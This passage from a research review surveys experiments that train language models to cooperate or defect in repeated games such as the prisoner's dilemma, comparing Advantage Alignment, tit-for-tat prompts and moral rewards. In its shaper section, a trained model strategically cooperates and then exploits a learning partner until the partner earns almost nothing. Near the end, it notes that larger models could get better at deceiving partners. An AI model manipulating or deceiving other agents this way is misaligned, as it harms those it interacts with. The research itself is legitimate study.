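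It also shows that old copies of a model are not varied enough as partners. Earlier versions of a model that is turning greedy are mostly just a little less greedy, so there may never be one that reliably retaliates. Weis and colleagues got small networks to cooperate through ordinary independent learning by mixing in randomly generated fixed strategies.

The trained models mostly played tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Against a constant defector, they lost only the first round, which gives an average of 0.9 over ten rounds instead of 1. In Split No-Comm, they earned about 86 per cent of what full cooperation would have earned. The first version of the paper describes their strategy there as closer to grim trigger.

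A new model learned to cooperate when it was trained on its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent. The new model was an ordinary independent learner. Because its partner reliably retaliated against defection, it didn't need a special algorithm or a built-in tendency to cooperate. Sandholm and Crites found the same with Q-learners playing against tit-for-tat.

Advantage Alignment doesn't always work. In the main experiments, which used eight seeds per game, two seeds ended in greedy play in Split No-Comm, two did so in Trust-and-Split, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. A trial with a model from another family diverged. Piche and colleagues trace the bad seeds to a technical fault in which the probabilities used to generate text no longer match those used to update the weights. The updates then get worse, and the model stops following the required answer format.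 If this diagnosis is right, better software could prevent some of the failures.

β, the strength of the extra term, also needs tuning, and the researchers used a different value in each game. If β is too small, the players learn to act greedily. If it is too large, a player can be rewarded for a bad history, because the extra term multiplies the player's own past advantages by the partner's present one, and two negative numbers give a positive product. A player who has done badly can therefore raise the term by hurting its partner.

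### Tit-for-tat by instruction

Telling a model to reciprocate takes much less effort than training it to. Piche and colleagues tried this with a separate tit-for-tat prompt for each game. It worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two harder games.

The difference probably comes from what the model has to work out. In the prisoner's dilemma, it only needs to copy a letter. In Split No-Comm, it must look at the partner's requests for three items, compare them with both players' values from that round, and decide whether they amount to defection. In Trust-and-Split, it must also check the partner's message against the hand the program revealed.

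One paragraph of text in the prompt was enough to make the models reciprocate in the simplest game, without reward training. Training helped them reciprocate where defection is harder to recognise. A larger model might do that from the prompt alone.

### Training on moral and group rewards

The reward need not be the player's own payoff. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt included only the previous round and labelled the moves "action1" and "action2". It also contained an instruction to get the highest possible score, which could conflict with the training reward. The table shows what the model learned against a tit-for-tat partner, over five seeds.

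| Training reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defects |
| Minus 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Almost never defects after cooperation, and mostly cooperates in general |
| Sum of both players' payoffs | Cooperates |
| Own payoff, with the same penalty of 3 | Avoids defecting after cooperation, but cooperates and defects about equally often overall |

In the first row, the model defected even against tit-for-tat, a partner that rewards cooperation, which looks like strong evidence that reward training produces defection. With these payoffs, however, cooperating is the better reply to tit-for-tat for any player with a discount factor above 1/3 (by the earlier algebra), although Tennant and colleagues describe defecting as an equilibrium against it.

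The model probably defected against tit-for-tat because its training counted only the current round. Tennant and colleagues used a standard software library for PPO. Garcia Segura and colleagues, who had to write their own version for repeated games, note that the library's default version treats each answer as a separate problem with an immediate reward. A learner trained that way effectively has a discount factor of zero, so defecting is always better. The learner facing a frozen Advantage Alignment agent was trained on discounted future rewards, which would explain why it did not defect.

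The last row fits this reading. After the partner has cooperated, defecting earns 4 − 3 = 1 against a cooperator and 1 − 3 = −2 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0 respectively. After the partner has defected, defecting carries no penalty and earns more than cooperating. A learner that maximises only the current round's reward should therefore learn tit-for-tat, and the model's behaviour is close to that.

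Training two models at the same time gave similar results, with slightly more defection under the last two rewards.

Training on the players' summed payoffs produces cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, models that Piche and colleagues trained this way earned the maximum with each other, but greedy models exploited them easily. Small networks trained on summed payoffs had the same weakness.

Tennant and colleagues also switched the reward halfway through training. The model first trained on its own payoff, which made it selfish, and then on one of the two purely moral rewards. It recovered only some cooperation during training, but in later tests it played much like models that had never been selfish.

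The models partly learned a habit tied to particular words. What they learned carried over to other simple games and to the new labels "action3" and "action4", but behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original labels. The model trained on summed payoffs also kept cooperating in a game where defecting would have produced the higher total. The other games were also two-player payoff tables in a similar format, so playing them well is weak evidence that the models learned a general principle.

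### A learner that ends up worse than a defector

A model trained on its own reward can earn even less than the payoff for mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired an ordinary learner with a shaper, a model trained to influence how its partner learns. The two played five consecutive games of twenty rounds each. The ordinary learner updated its weights after each game. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after all five games, so its reward included the effects of its partner's learning.

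The shaper ended with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10, less than the partner would have earned by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. Unlike the frozen GPT-OSS-120B, this partner was still learning, and its learning made it exploitable.

The researchers also varied how cooperative the victim was at the start by choosing action labels for which the untrained model cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. This is one of the few direct tests of how much a starting disposition matters.

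| Victim's initial cooperation | Shaper's reward per round | Victim's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| About 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| About 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

The shaper had to cooperate for longer with victims that started out less cooperative before it could exploit them, but all three victims ended up with almost nothing.

Shaping can also help both players. When the researchers gave the shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation, every run ended in cooperation, and the ordinary learner earned 2.86 per round. Without shaping, both players still ended at 1. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected, probably because it no longer had a reason to punish.

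### What the prior changes

The evidence is fairly clear that a model's prior doesn't change the outcome of independent training in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Models from several families, trained with two different algorithms, all moved to mutual defection. The result differed only when researchers changed the reward, the partner or how training assigned credit.

The prior may delay defection, but this is less certain. Models that start out cooperating take some time to stop, but a blank network also cooperates some of the time at first, by chance. Nobody in these studies trained a blank network with the same algorithm, batch size and discount factor, so there is no baseline for measuring a delay.

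An extremely strong prior could in principle protect cooperation by keeping the model from ever trying to defect. But if a batch contains 128 games of ten moves each, a model that defects once in a thousand moves still produces more than one defection per batch on average. Training can reinforce that move as soon as it appears with a positive advantage. Only a model that defects far less often would delay this for long, and the bonus for varied moves would push even that model to defect more.

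A direct test would start versions of one model at different cooperation rates, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did with labels, and then train each version against a copy of itself. Counting the steps until the average reward falls below 1.5 would measure the delay. Varying the penalty for drifting from the original model would show how strong it must be to preserve the prior.

The models trained on reward in these three studies had at most 8 billion weights. A larger model might respond differently because it could recognise a retaliating partner within a game and adapt, as the small networks of Weis and colleagues did. It could equally become better at deceiving its partner. Letting models reason at length during training could make cooperation more or less likely, since they could use the extra text to plan for the whole game or to justify defecting now.

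Two-player games also make reciprocity unusually easy. A player can retaliate against the one who defected, and that player can see why. This is much harder in a public-goods game or the fishery. Mao and Perrault trained seven copies of a small model in gridworlds, but none of the three studies here has more than two players. Advantage Alignment worked for small networks in a seven-player orchard, so a natural next experiment would be to train language models in the GovSim fishery with and without its extra term.
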